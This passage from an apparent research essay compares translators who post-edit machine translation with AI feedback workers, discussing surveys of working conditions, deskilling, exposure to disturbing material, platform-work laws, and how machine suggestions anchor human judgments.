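- security, meaning whether they can count on having work next month;
- health, both physical and mental.

A translator who earns €50 an hour correcting isolated sentences, and can't ask the client what the sentences mean, is well paid but has little control. The same translator may find the machine's drafts useful and still dislike the job as the agency has set it up.

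*Love's labour's found* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026) applied a similar list from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, to a 2023 survey of 216 freelance translators in the UK. About 69% found their work fulfilling and 53% were satisfied with their working conditions. But 72% thought conditions had got worse, about 40% felt they had little or no control over them, and 40% thought the public saw translators as unimportant.

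The translators' written comments were more negative than their ratings. Of 65 comments about the intensity of the work, for instance, 58 were negative. People with a complaint are more likely to comment, so the ratings are probably a better guide to how most translators felt. Even in the ratings, though, many reported both fulfilling work and worsening conditions.

### A survey of British translators

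The most detailed evidence on post-editing and welfare comes from Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025), in *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life*. In summer 2024 they surveyed members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI). They analysed 381 responses, leaving out people who worked only in-house. Members rated statements such as "I enjoy my work" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

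The table matches some of the survey's measures to the parts of welfare. The scores for academics come from a 2019 study of nine British universities.

| Part of welfare | Measure in the survey | Translators | Academics | With more post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Control at work | 2.91 | 3.45 | Lower |
| Skill | Fit between skills and job | 3.67 | Not measured | Lower |
| Recognition | No direct measure; the nearest is relations with clients and agencies | 3.75 | 3.44 | Lower |
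| Security | Career success and sustainability | 2.85 | Not measured | No significant link |
| Health | General wellbeing | 3.52 | 3.44 | Lower |
| Health | Freedom from stress | 3.35 | 3.11 | No significant link |

Translators' overall satisfaction was moderately high. Their quality of working life averaged 3.58, compared with 3.43 for the academics, and their satisfaction with matters specific to translation averaged 3.30. Control was the only measure used for both groups on which translators scored lower. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that freelancers have too little influence over how clients arrange the work.

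Post-editing itself was unpopular. Members tended not to enjoy it (2.36) and were slightly unwilling to take it on (2.63). A third did none.

Members who did more post-editing scored lower on seven measures, and the link was strongest for the fit between skills and job. Four of the measures are in the table. The other three were professional network, overall quality of working life and perceived fairness of pay, although the report's summary lists overall satisfaction instead of overall quality of working life.

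Two scores were higher among people who did more post-editing, but the report is inconsistent about which two. Its summary lists engagement with post-editing (willingness to take it on) and enjoyment of it. The detailed findings list a positive attitude to translation technology and a belief that machine translation is useful, and separately link more post-editing with more engagement. Either way, these people thought better of the task or the technology but had worse working lives. A company that only asks translators whether they like the tool could miss that their working lives are worse.

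Sakamoto and colleagues rank the links by strength but don't report their size, so some could be quite weak. With 381 people, a correlation of about 0.1 is enough to be statistically significant, but it would account for only 1% of the variation in scores.

Two-thirds of members planned to stay in the profession for at least five years. Neither willingness to post-edit nor enjoyment of it predicted these plans. According to the summary, the same was true more broadly of factors related to post-editing, but the detailed findings give no result for the amount of post-editing. The amount could still matter indirectly, because members who did more post-editing felt less in control, and a sense of control was among the three measures most closely linked with plans to stay.

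Translators' career plans may also have changed since 2024. In the Quebec survey of late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues found that 29% of 197 respondents were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI tools, and another 18% were undecided. More respondents were ambivalent about AI (44%) than negative (just over a fifth).

### Why the correlation doesn't establish a cause

Suppose translators who depend on agencies spend 40% of their time post-editing and rate their control at 2.7, while those with their own clients spend 10% and rate it at 3.2. A survey of both groups would find that translators who post-edit more report less control. But if agencies give translators little say over any kind of work, removing the post-editing would not change anyone's rating.

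The British results are compatible with this explanation. Members with more direct clients felt more in control, had better professional networks and thought their pay was fairer. They were also less willing to post-edit. Sakamoto and colleagues examined each association separately, so they can't tell how much of the association with post-editing reflects working with agencies.

Causation could also run the other way. A translator who is losing clients, and would be unhappy anyway, may accept post-editing they would once have refused. This explanation fits the evidence less well, because members who did more post-editing did not rate the success and sustainability of their careers significantly lower.

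Sakamoto and colleagues write that the amount of post-editing "negatively affects" working lives, but their data can't show this. Post-editing may still be harmful, since correcting drafts all day could plausibly leave someone feeling that their skills are going to waste.

A better test would follow the same translators for several years and check whether their scores fall as their share of post-editing rises. ITI hopes to repeat the survey periodically (ITI, 2026). Repeat surveys would show trends among members as a whole, but they would help establish cause only if researchers could link each person's answers across surveys.

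### Digital Taylorism

The way companies organise post-editing may harm translators more than the correcting itself. Moorkens (2020), in *A tiny cog in a large machine*, describes how large translation companies have begun to split work into small pieces and define and monitor each step. Moorkens calls this digital Taylorism, after Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who timed factory work in the early 1900s and prescribed how workers should do each part.

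Suppose an agency has to translate a manual of 4,000 sentences in a day. It gives each of 20 translators 200 sentences with machine drafts to correct, and software records how long they take and how much of the drafts they change. Nobody reads the whole manual. The translators can't decide how to handle a term that recurs throughout it, and they have no finished text to be proud of. If one of them complains, the agency can give that translator's remaining sentences to somebody else.

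Taylor thought money was enough to motivate workers, and efficient ones could in theory earn a bonus. In a later article, *Are working systems making the audiovisual translation industry less sustainable?*, Moorkens (2021) writes that the bonus for micromanaged freelancers is being kept on for the next project. Moorkens draws on the psychologist Frederick Herzberg, who distinguished what prevents dissatisfaction, such as adequate pay and security, from what motivates people, such as achievement, recognition and personal growth. On this view, higher pay may get fragmented work done but won't make it satisfying.

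Moorkens accepts that the system suits many people who translate part-time or don't want a long-term relationship with a company. Moorkens's account covers particular kinds of work, especially platform work and fast jobs such as subtitling, and doesn't measure how many translators work this way. Freelancers also have a freedom over their hours that Taylor's factory workers lacked. In the survey by Penet and colleagues, 202 of 272 comments about working time were positive, mainly because translators could set their own hours. Most negative comments complained that tight deadlines had taken that choice away.

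### Whether post-editing erodes skill

In 1974 the American writer Harry Braverman argued that when managers separate the planning of a job from its execution, they can hire cheaper, less skilled people to do the work. Critics of post-editing see a similar separation in translation, because the machine supplies the wording and the translator corrects it. Baumgarten and Bourgadel describe post-editing tasks as uncreative, laborious and largely underpaid.

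This deskilling argument can mean that post-editing needs less skill than translation, or that translators who do it lose skills they already have. The British survey suggests that post-editors feel their skills are underused, but that doesn't mean a less skilled person could do the job as well. The students in Geneva corrected only half of the errors in their drafts. An agency may hire cheaper people anyway, because a client who can't read both languages won't notice the errors left in the text.

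There is little direct evidence on whether translators lose skill, and the clearest warning comes from medicine. In a 2025 study at four Polish centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI to help detect them, and in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed as well. Post-editors may also keep practising more of their job than these doctors did, because comparing the source with the machine draft still requires a good knowledge of both languages, but they get less practice at wording a translation themselves.

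New translators may be worse off, because they may never learn to translate well without a draft. They may also find it harder to get training. Of 48 people in the Quebec survey who could supervise student placements, 23 said AI tools had made them less willing or no longer willing to do so, while seven had become more willing.

### Translators who like post-editing

Some translators do not experience post-editing as a loss. Guerberof Arenas (2013), in *What do professional translators think about post-editing?*, surveyed 24 translators who had worked with good drafts from an older statistical system. Seven liked using machine translation, nine disliked it and eight were indifferent. Those who liked it said it saved typing, kept the wording consistent and made them more productive. Three of the five who disliked it most did no post-editing.

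Of the 20 who answered a question about experience, 11 said that experience had made machine errors easier to spot, and nobody said it had made them harder. This is only somewhat reassuring about deskilling, because people can't easily tell when they have started missing errors.

In the British survey, specialists in scientific subjects were more willing to post-edit than specialists in the humanities (2.88 compared with 2.50). Willingness began to decline after about ten years in the profession. Affiliates, the most willing grade of ITI members, were only neutral on average.

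The translators who like post-editing have a reasonable case, particularly in technical work. If a manual repeats the same warning in slightly different words 50 times, a good draft spares the translator some dull typing and leaves more time for the difficult passages. But this depends on who controls the time saved. If the agency shortens the deadline by the same amount, the translator does less dull typing but has no extra time for more interesting work.

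### Control, secrecy and insecurity in feedback work

Some translators are considering feedback work themselves. The jobs that members of the British institute planned to switch to, or do alongside translation, included "linguistic analyst for AI developers", although many members blamed AI for their shortage of translation work.

No survey of feedback workers is comparable to the British survey, which used standard scales and sampled from a known membership. Most of the evidence about feedback workers comes from unions, campaign groups and journalists. It is good evidence that certain problems exist, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

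*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, contains the union survey of pay among 160 US data workers. It also describes unclear standards for evaluating work, inadequate training, dead-end jobs and sudden loss of access to tasks. Workers did value the flexibility, as freelance translators do.

Outsourcing companies, which employ many of the workers in poorer countries, can control them much more closely. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, a 2026 study, describes surveillance and performance monitoring as central to data work at these companies. It also describes how non-disclosure agreements limit what employees can say. It notes that earlier research relied mainly on interviews and surveys, and seldom on the contracts that set people's hours and duties.

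Secrecy makes data workers hard to interview. For a 2025 report, the labour rights group Equidem approached 105 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, of whom 75 declined to talk, and 110 in Kenya, of whom 68 declined. The main reason was fear of breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The people with the worst experiences may have been the most eager to speak or the most afraid to, so it is unclear which way the refusals bias the results.

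One worker's account shows how secrecy, monitoring and insecurity can combine. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them"), a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya says she lost her marketing work because of ChatGPT. Mercor then hired her to write example chatbot questions, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. She had to install monitoring software, and managers called the company behind the model only "the client".

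Katya liked the work and thought it paid well. But the project stopped two days after she started, and several days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving for the rent on a new flat. With its next offer, Mercor asked her to join an introductory video call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

### Disturbing material and training a replacement

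Some feedback work also exposes people to violent material. To train a model to write autopsy reports, for example, people have to sort and label thousands of crime-scene images, according to AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). One person who rated Google's AI outputs told the *Guardian* in 2025 that nobody had warned her the job would involve distressing content.

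The strongest medical evidence concerns content moderators, who review harmful posts on social media. In 2024 a Kenyan doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated posts for Facebook. They had volunteered for assessment as part of a lawsuit, so this doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators. It is an even weaker guide to feedback workers, many of whom work on tax questions or computer code. But it suggests that labelling violent images for a model could cause serious harm, because the work is so similar.

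In the US survey, 52% of feedback workers also believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. People in these groups may object to a project but feel unable to turn it down.

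*WIRED* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. According to internal documents seen by *WIRED*, the company also appeared to be using raters' work to train a system that would rate responses automatically. The documents don't establish that this system caused the layoffs, but the raters had good reason to worry about being replaced.

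### Harms with no counterpart in translation

Translators face milder forms of most of these problems. They sign confidentiality agreements, agencies stop sending them work without explanation, and companies train translation systems on their corrections. Some translate testimony about torture or war crimes, which can be as distressing as the material labellers see.

Post-editing has no task equivalent to provoking a machine into producing violent or abusive material. A developer that wants its model to refuse requests for such material may pay people to coax harmful answers out of it and then label them. These workers have to imagine the abuse as well as read it, and the better they do the job, the more of it the model produces.

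Translators also normally know what a text is for, because they need to know who will read it, even if they can't name the client in public. Katya could not find out whose model she was training or why. A worker in that position can't take pride in the result or refuse to contribute to a product they would object to.

The prospect of training a replacement is less specific to feedback work, since a translator's corrections can do that too. But the translator also produces a text that somebody wanted to read, while a feedback worker's job is usually only to improve or test the model. This makes the prospect harder for the feedback worker to ignore.

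### Professional bodies and worker associations

Translators' associations have begun to treat wellbeing as a professional concern. In 2025, the International Federation of Translators published the *FIT Position Paper on the Wellbeing of Professional Translators, Interpreters and Terminologists*, by Hubscher-Davidson, Tuominen and colleagues. But associations can only advise the agencies that decide how to organise the work.

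Sakamoto and colleagues recommend that agencies involve freelancers in arranging jobs, offer a steadier supply of work and urgently review how they pay for post-editing. They also suggest that translators look for more clients who hire them directly. That may help, but the evidence is another correlation, and translators who are already confident and well connected may find it easier to attract such clients.

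Feedback workers are organising too, although they don't belong to a long-established profession. Kenyan workers have formed the Data Labelers Association, and in Nairobi in April 2025, unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in six countries, including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany, researched conditions in their own workplaces with their colleagues. People may speak more openly to a colleague than to an outside researcher, but they still risk breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

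Some labelling companies offer support to workers who handle distressing material. According to *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a project that tests the safety of AI models in several languages and cultures, both companies that supplied its annotators had structured care for people doing sensitive tasks. Such care is useful only if workers can use it without losing pay or falling behind their targets.

### New laws on platform work

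The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which governments adopted in October 2024, deals with insecurity and monitoring more directly. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains that the law will presume someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists further rights for people whose work is managed by software. They can find out about the automated systems, contest decisions that affect their working conditions and have a person review the significant ones. If a platform closed a translator's account because of an automated quality score, the translator could therefore ask for a person to review the decision.

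Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and nearly all missed the deadline. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) gives the final number as four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries met the deadline"; Haász, 2026) lists with the other three.

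The directive will help only some translators and feedback workers. It covers online work done within the EU, wherever the platform is based, but not work done by someone in Kenya who labels data for a European client. It also concerns platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, so a traditional agency whose managers send out jobs by email may fall outside it. And some freelance translators would rather not become employees, because they value choosing their own hours and clients.

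On 12 June 2026 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted a geographically broader measure, Convention No. 193 on platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation. Some of its protections, including the right to bargain collectively, apply even to the self-employed. So does the right to a safe and healthy working environment, which could matter to people who label violent images.

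However, the convention binds only the countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect 12 months after two countries ratify them, so this one can't take effect before mid-2027. Whether it then helps a labeller in Nairobi depends on whether Kenya ratifies it and makes the outsourcing companies comply.

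## How far the comparison between translators and feedback workers holds

Predicting what happens to feedback workers from what happened to translators depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Correcting machine drafts changed translators' judgments and working conditions.
2. Features of the task caused those changes, mainly a fluent draft, little time and pay tied to speed.
3. Some feedback work has the same features.
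4. That work should therefore have similar effects.

The evidence that translators' judgments changed is fairly good, because experiments compared people who saw a draft with people who didn't. The evidence on working conditions comes mostly from surveys taken after post-editing had become common, so there is little to compare their results with.

### Whether the task caused the changes

The task of correcting a draft explains much of the change in translators' judgments. Green and colleagues chose at random which sentences came with a draft, so differences in the translators' habits, clients or incomes can't account for the result. The effect of pay is less certain. A low per-word rate gives translators a reason to hurry, but the surveys of rates didn't count the errors left in the texts.

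Working conditions could also have worsened because demand for translation fell and translators lost bargaining power. Penet, Walker and Lambert attribute the strain on British freelancers to economic and organisational developments as well as technology. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which 36% of translators had lost work to AI. Translators who are short of work may accept lower rates for any kind of job.

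Post-editing rates in Switzerland suggest that bargaining power matters a great deal. Freelancers there charged direct clients nearly twice as much per hour as they charged agencies, although few reported an agency rate. The work is much the same for both, so the type of buyer probably explains most of the gap.

These two explanations overlap. A client who believes the machine has done most of the work will offer less for the rest, and may think more people can do it, so machine drafts can themselves weaken translators' bargaining power. But the same wouldn't happen to a feedback worker whose knowledge is scarce. bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists who train models, though it describes even these workers as expendable. To predict what a feedback worker will earn, we need to know how many other people could do the job, and we can't learn that from research on post-editing.

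### Time and pay in feedback work

Feedback workers nearly always judge fluent text, but their time and pay vary. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list time pressure among the problems of US data workers. But 凤凰网 describes a Mercor project on which a single task took several hours. Nieman Lab reports that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays by the hour. A worker with an hourly wage and no tight time limit loses no pay by opening a source, so the evidence from translators paid by the word is a poor guide to that worker's behavior.

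### Judging without a source text

Translators can check a draft against its source text. The original lease, for example, shows whether the tenant "can" or "must" return the keys. Many of the preferences feedback workers give have no comparable standard, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder. A worker who picks the "wrong" letter hasn't missed an error in the usual sense, so the research on missed errors doesn't apply. The research on anchoring still applies, and anchoring may even be stronger when several answers are defensible.

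But having a source text does not ensure that translators mark the same errors. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional translators independently marked the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. On average, a professional found only 47% of the errors that another had marked, although both could see the source.

Translators also disagree about what a translation is for. Of the 19 whom Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed, those who worked on legal and medical texts cared most about consistency and literal accuracy. Those who translated marketing or literature thought more about the effect on the reader, and one said that a text about meditation "has to be meditative". Some feedback workers do have a standard to check against, as when someone reviewing tax advice can consult the tax code. The objection that feedback workers lack a standard is therefore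 a good one for predictions about matters of taste, but weak elsewhere.

### Losing a craft

Post-editing replaced work that many translators had trained for and enjoyed. Seven of the 19 interviewees described reading a text through before starting, to learn its terms, tone or general feel. A translator who receives 200 unconnected sentences with machine drafts can't do this.

Most feedback workers have no earlier version of their job to miss. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic recruited annotators for a 2022 project from among the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk, without selecting them for the quality of their labels. More than 70% of its annotators had an undergraduate or master's education, but they could hardly have practised rating chatbots before.

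Feedback workers can be disappointed for different reasons than translators. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 data annotators in India, many of them engineering graduates who had hoped the job would lead to work on technology such as self-driving cars. They found little chance of promotion or of moving into technical jobs. In a satisfaction survey, they might give the same low scores as translators who dislike post-editing. But a change that might help translators, such as giving them whole documents to work on, wouldn't provide the careers these annotators had hoped for.

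Translators' loss of a craft is therefore a reason to doubt what their experience predicts about feedback workers' welfare. It matters little for predictions about feedback workers' judgments, because machine suggestions also influenced students and crowdworkers who had no craft to lose.

### Training data and readers

Translators produce texts for readers, but they have also long supplied training data, as feedback workers do. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) treats translation memories as a form of supervised training data, since they pair source sentences with translations that a person wrote or approved.

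Translators probably hear about the mistakes they miss more often than feedback workers do, because a translation usually has a reader who may notice them. If a translated lease gives the wrong deadline, the landlord complains to the agency and the translator may hear about it. A feedback worker who approves the same mistake may never find out. Feedback workers could therefore be slower than translators to learn which fluent sentences to distrust, though nobody seems to have tested this.

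### What expertise changes

Many of the translation experiments used professional translators, while feedback workers range from crowdworkers to doctors. If expertise protects people from a draft's influence, that influence could be stronger on less experienced feedback workers than on translators.

*Investigating post-editing* (Stasimioti and Sosoni, 2021) compared ten experienced translators with ten novices who had worked for at most three years. All of them corrected the same two Greek drafts, which Google had translated from English texts of about 140 words. Roughly 40 words in each draft needed changing. The experienced translators changed 26 of them correctly and took 7.2 minutes per text, while the novices changed 17 correctly and took 8.8 minutes.

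However, the experienced translators also made about eight needless changes per text, twice as many as the novices, even though they had been told to keep as much of the draft as possible and leave the style alone. If these edits were used as preference data, each needless change would be a misleading example. The counts depend on one annotator's view of what needed changing, and the participants had no dictionaries or internet access.

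Other comparisons found smaller differences. Stasimioti and Sosoni cite a 2019 study by Nitzke in which 12 professionals and 12 students didn't differ significantly in how long they took or how much they typed. In Daems's experiments, professionals made fewer errors of meaning than students, but the two groups' texts were similar in overall quality. The difference between post-editing and translating from scratch was usually larger than the difference between the two groups. That supports the idea that the task itself causes many of the effects, and that they will carry over to other people who do similar work.

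Expertise seems to matter more for judging translations than for correcting them. Castilho and colleagues warned in 2017 that crowdworkers might not notice subtle differences between translations. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark the errors in translations that crowdworkers had already rated for a research competition. The professionals ranked the translation systems quite differently from the crowdworkers and clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' judgments more closely than the crowdworkers' ratings did.

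Popov and colleagues made a more recent comparison, using translations mostly from modern systems. They used two professionals' marks as an answer key and compared other people's marks with it. The bilingual assessors in the table were Russian speakers with excellent English but no training in translation. The annotators in the last row came from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and used a quicker method.

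| | Errors found | Major errors found | Marks that matched the key | Typical time per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 47% | 65% | 44% | 14 minutes |
| Bilingual assessors, two translations shown | 39% | 56% | 47% | 5 minutes |
| Bilingual assessors, one translation shown | 32% | 50% | 46% | 5 minutes |
| WMT annotators | 12% | 27% | 62% | About 68 seconds |

The professionals found the most errors, but they also spent nearly three times as long as the assessors. The answer key also favours the professionals, because assessors got no credit for noticing real errors that both professionals had overlooked. So the table can't show how much of the gap comes from expertise. A developer who hires experts but gives them only a minute per item may get little of the benefit.

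AI can now match the professionals at this task. A combination of three models found 60% of the errors listed in the key, and 46% of its marks matched errors in the key. It cost about $1,720 per 10,000 segments, compared with about $48,900 for one professional's judgments.

### Four feedback tasks

The table shows which effects of post-editing each kind of feedback work is likely to share.

| Task | Keeping the machine's wording or answer | Missing errors in fluent text | Feeling that skills go unused |
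|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a full response | Likely | Likely, especially omissions | Depends on how much the worker may rewrite |
| Checking pre-filled labels | Likely | Likely where the machine marked nothing | Likely |
| Comparing two answers | Unlikely | Likely when both share the error | Likely |
| Writing a scoring guide | Unlikely, unless AI drafts it | Not in the same form | Unlikely |

**Editing a full response** is the feedback task closest to post-editing, so edited responses should keep much of the model's vocabulary and structure. Omissions are hard to notice without a source text to compare against. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and the answer leaves out the risk to the kidneys. To notice this, the worker has to know about the risk already or think to look it up.

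We need the translation evidence least for **checking pre-filled labels**, because experiments have directly measured how such labels affect annotators. In a small test by Popov and colleagues, one group of professional translators first worked alone and marked an average of 5.6 errors per segment. After seeing an AI report that listed an average of 8.1, they raised their own average to 7.0. They also lowered their average accuracy score from 76.6 to 72.3, closer to the AI's 60.2.

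A second group saw the report before marking anything and ended with only 6.0 errors. If early suggestions influenced people more, this group should have ended up closer to the AI than the first. But the groups were made up of different people, and nobody recorded how many errors the second group would have marked unaided. People revising their own finished marks may also find it easier to mark another error than to remove a mark.

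When a program finds as many errors as a professional does, a checker who accepts more of its marks may be improving the annotations, but the developer still loses the checker's independent opinion.

**Comparing two answers** doesn't involve editing a draft, so the results should show nothing like post-editese. Seeing two versions may also help people notice errors. The bilingual assessors found 39% of errors when they saw two translations of the same sentence and 32% when they saw one, in about the same amount of time. Two translations rarely have errors in the same place, so a difference between them shows where to look, but this doesn't help when both answers share a mistake.

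Feedback work may leave people feeling that their skills are wasted, perhaps more than post-editing does. Raters who only compare answers write nothing, while translators who correct a draft still write some of the final text. Hours of close reading with little else to do could also be tiring, though the evidence for this is weak even in translation.

**Writing a scoring guide** is closer to translating from scratch. 凤凰网 explains that companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria because no objective test can show whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good. The criteria for a financial analysis might require the answer to state its assumptions about growth and keep revenue separate from profit.

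An expert who writes a grading guide from a blank page has no machine draft to anchor them, and uses more of what they know. They also set the standard for judging others' work, which should give them more control than a post-editor has. But a criterion they forget can affect every answer graded with the guide, whereas an error missed in one response affects only that example. The job is still not secure, as Katya found when her project disappeared.

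If AI drafts the guide, the expert becomes an editor again and may overlook missing criteria, much as the policy experts overlooked topics missing from GPT-4's list.

### Translators who now do feedback work

The most direct test would be to follow translators as they move into feedback work. No published study appears to have done this, and most of the evidence comes from job advertisements.

Some jobs combine the two kinds of work. Welocalize's *Turkish (Turkey) Translation Quality Rater* advertises a freelance role in which one person edits machine-translated customer service messages, rates the severity of errors and writes translations that serve as reference data for training models. Part of this job is post-editing, so research on post-editing applies directly to that part.

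Translators' professional background may earn them very little in feedback work. In an undated advertisement, Scale AI sought professional translators, among others, for remote work in Turkey at $3.24 to $4.51 an hour. The listing gave translation experience as one of several alternatives to studying or working in a field related to writing, and required none of these backgrounds. This is only one project, but translators can't count on feedback work to reward their training better than post-editing does.

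Personal accounts have added little so far. *The Way of the Translator Towards AI Annotation*, published by the translation software company Bureau Works, is a translator's introduction to the field. It mentions that former translation agencies are among the subcontractors that supply annotation, so some translators who move into annotation may still work for the same kind of company.

Experiments provide better evidence about translators' judgments. The professionals who checked GPT-4's error marks were briefly doing feedback work, and the machine's suggestions still influenced them despite their training. But these experiments can't show what it is like to do such work for a living.

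Journalists have also taken up feedback work. Nieman Lab found that those working for Outlier ranged from beginners to reporters with more than a decade of experience. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Darius Osborne says he couldn't find an entry-level newsroom job after university and became a data labelling analyst for Meta. He considered himself "one of the more blessed people". An experienced reporter might see the same job as a step down, so surveys of feedback workers' welfare would be much easier to interpret if they asked what the workers did before and what they had hoped to do.

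Translators who correct machine drafts and also rate or edit AI outputs in the same month would be especially useful to study. After each kind of work, researchers could ask them to rate how much control they had and how much they used their skills. Researchers could also plant similar errors in the translations and model responses the translators check. Because the same people would do both jobs, differences in training or temperament couldn't explain the results. Differences in pay and deadlines still could, so researchers would have to keep those equal or record them for every job.
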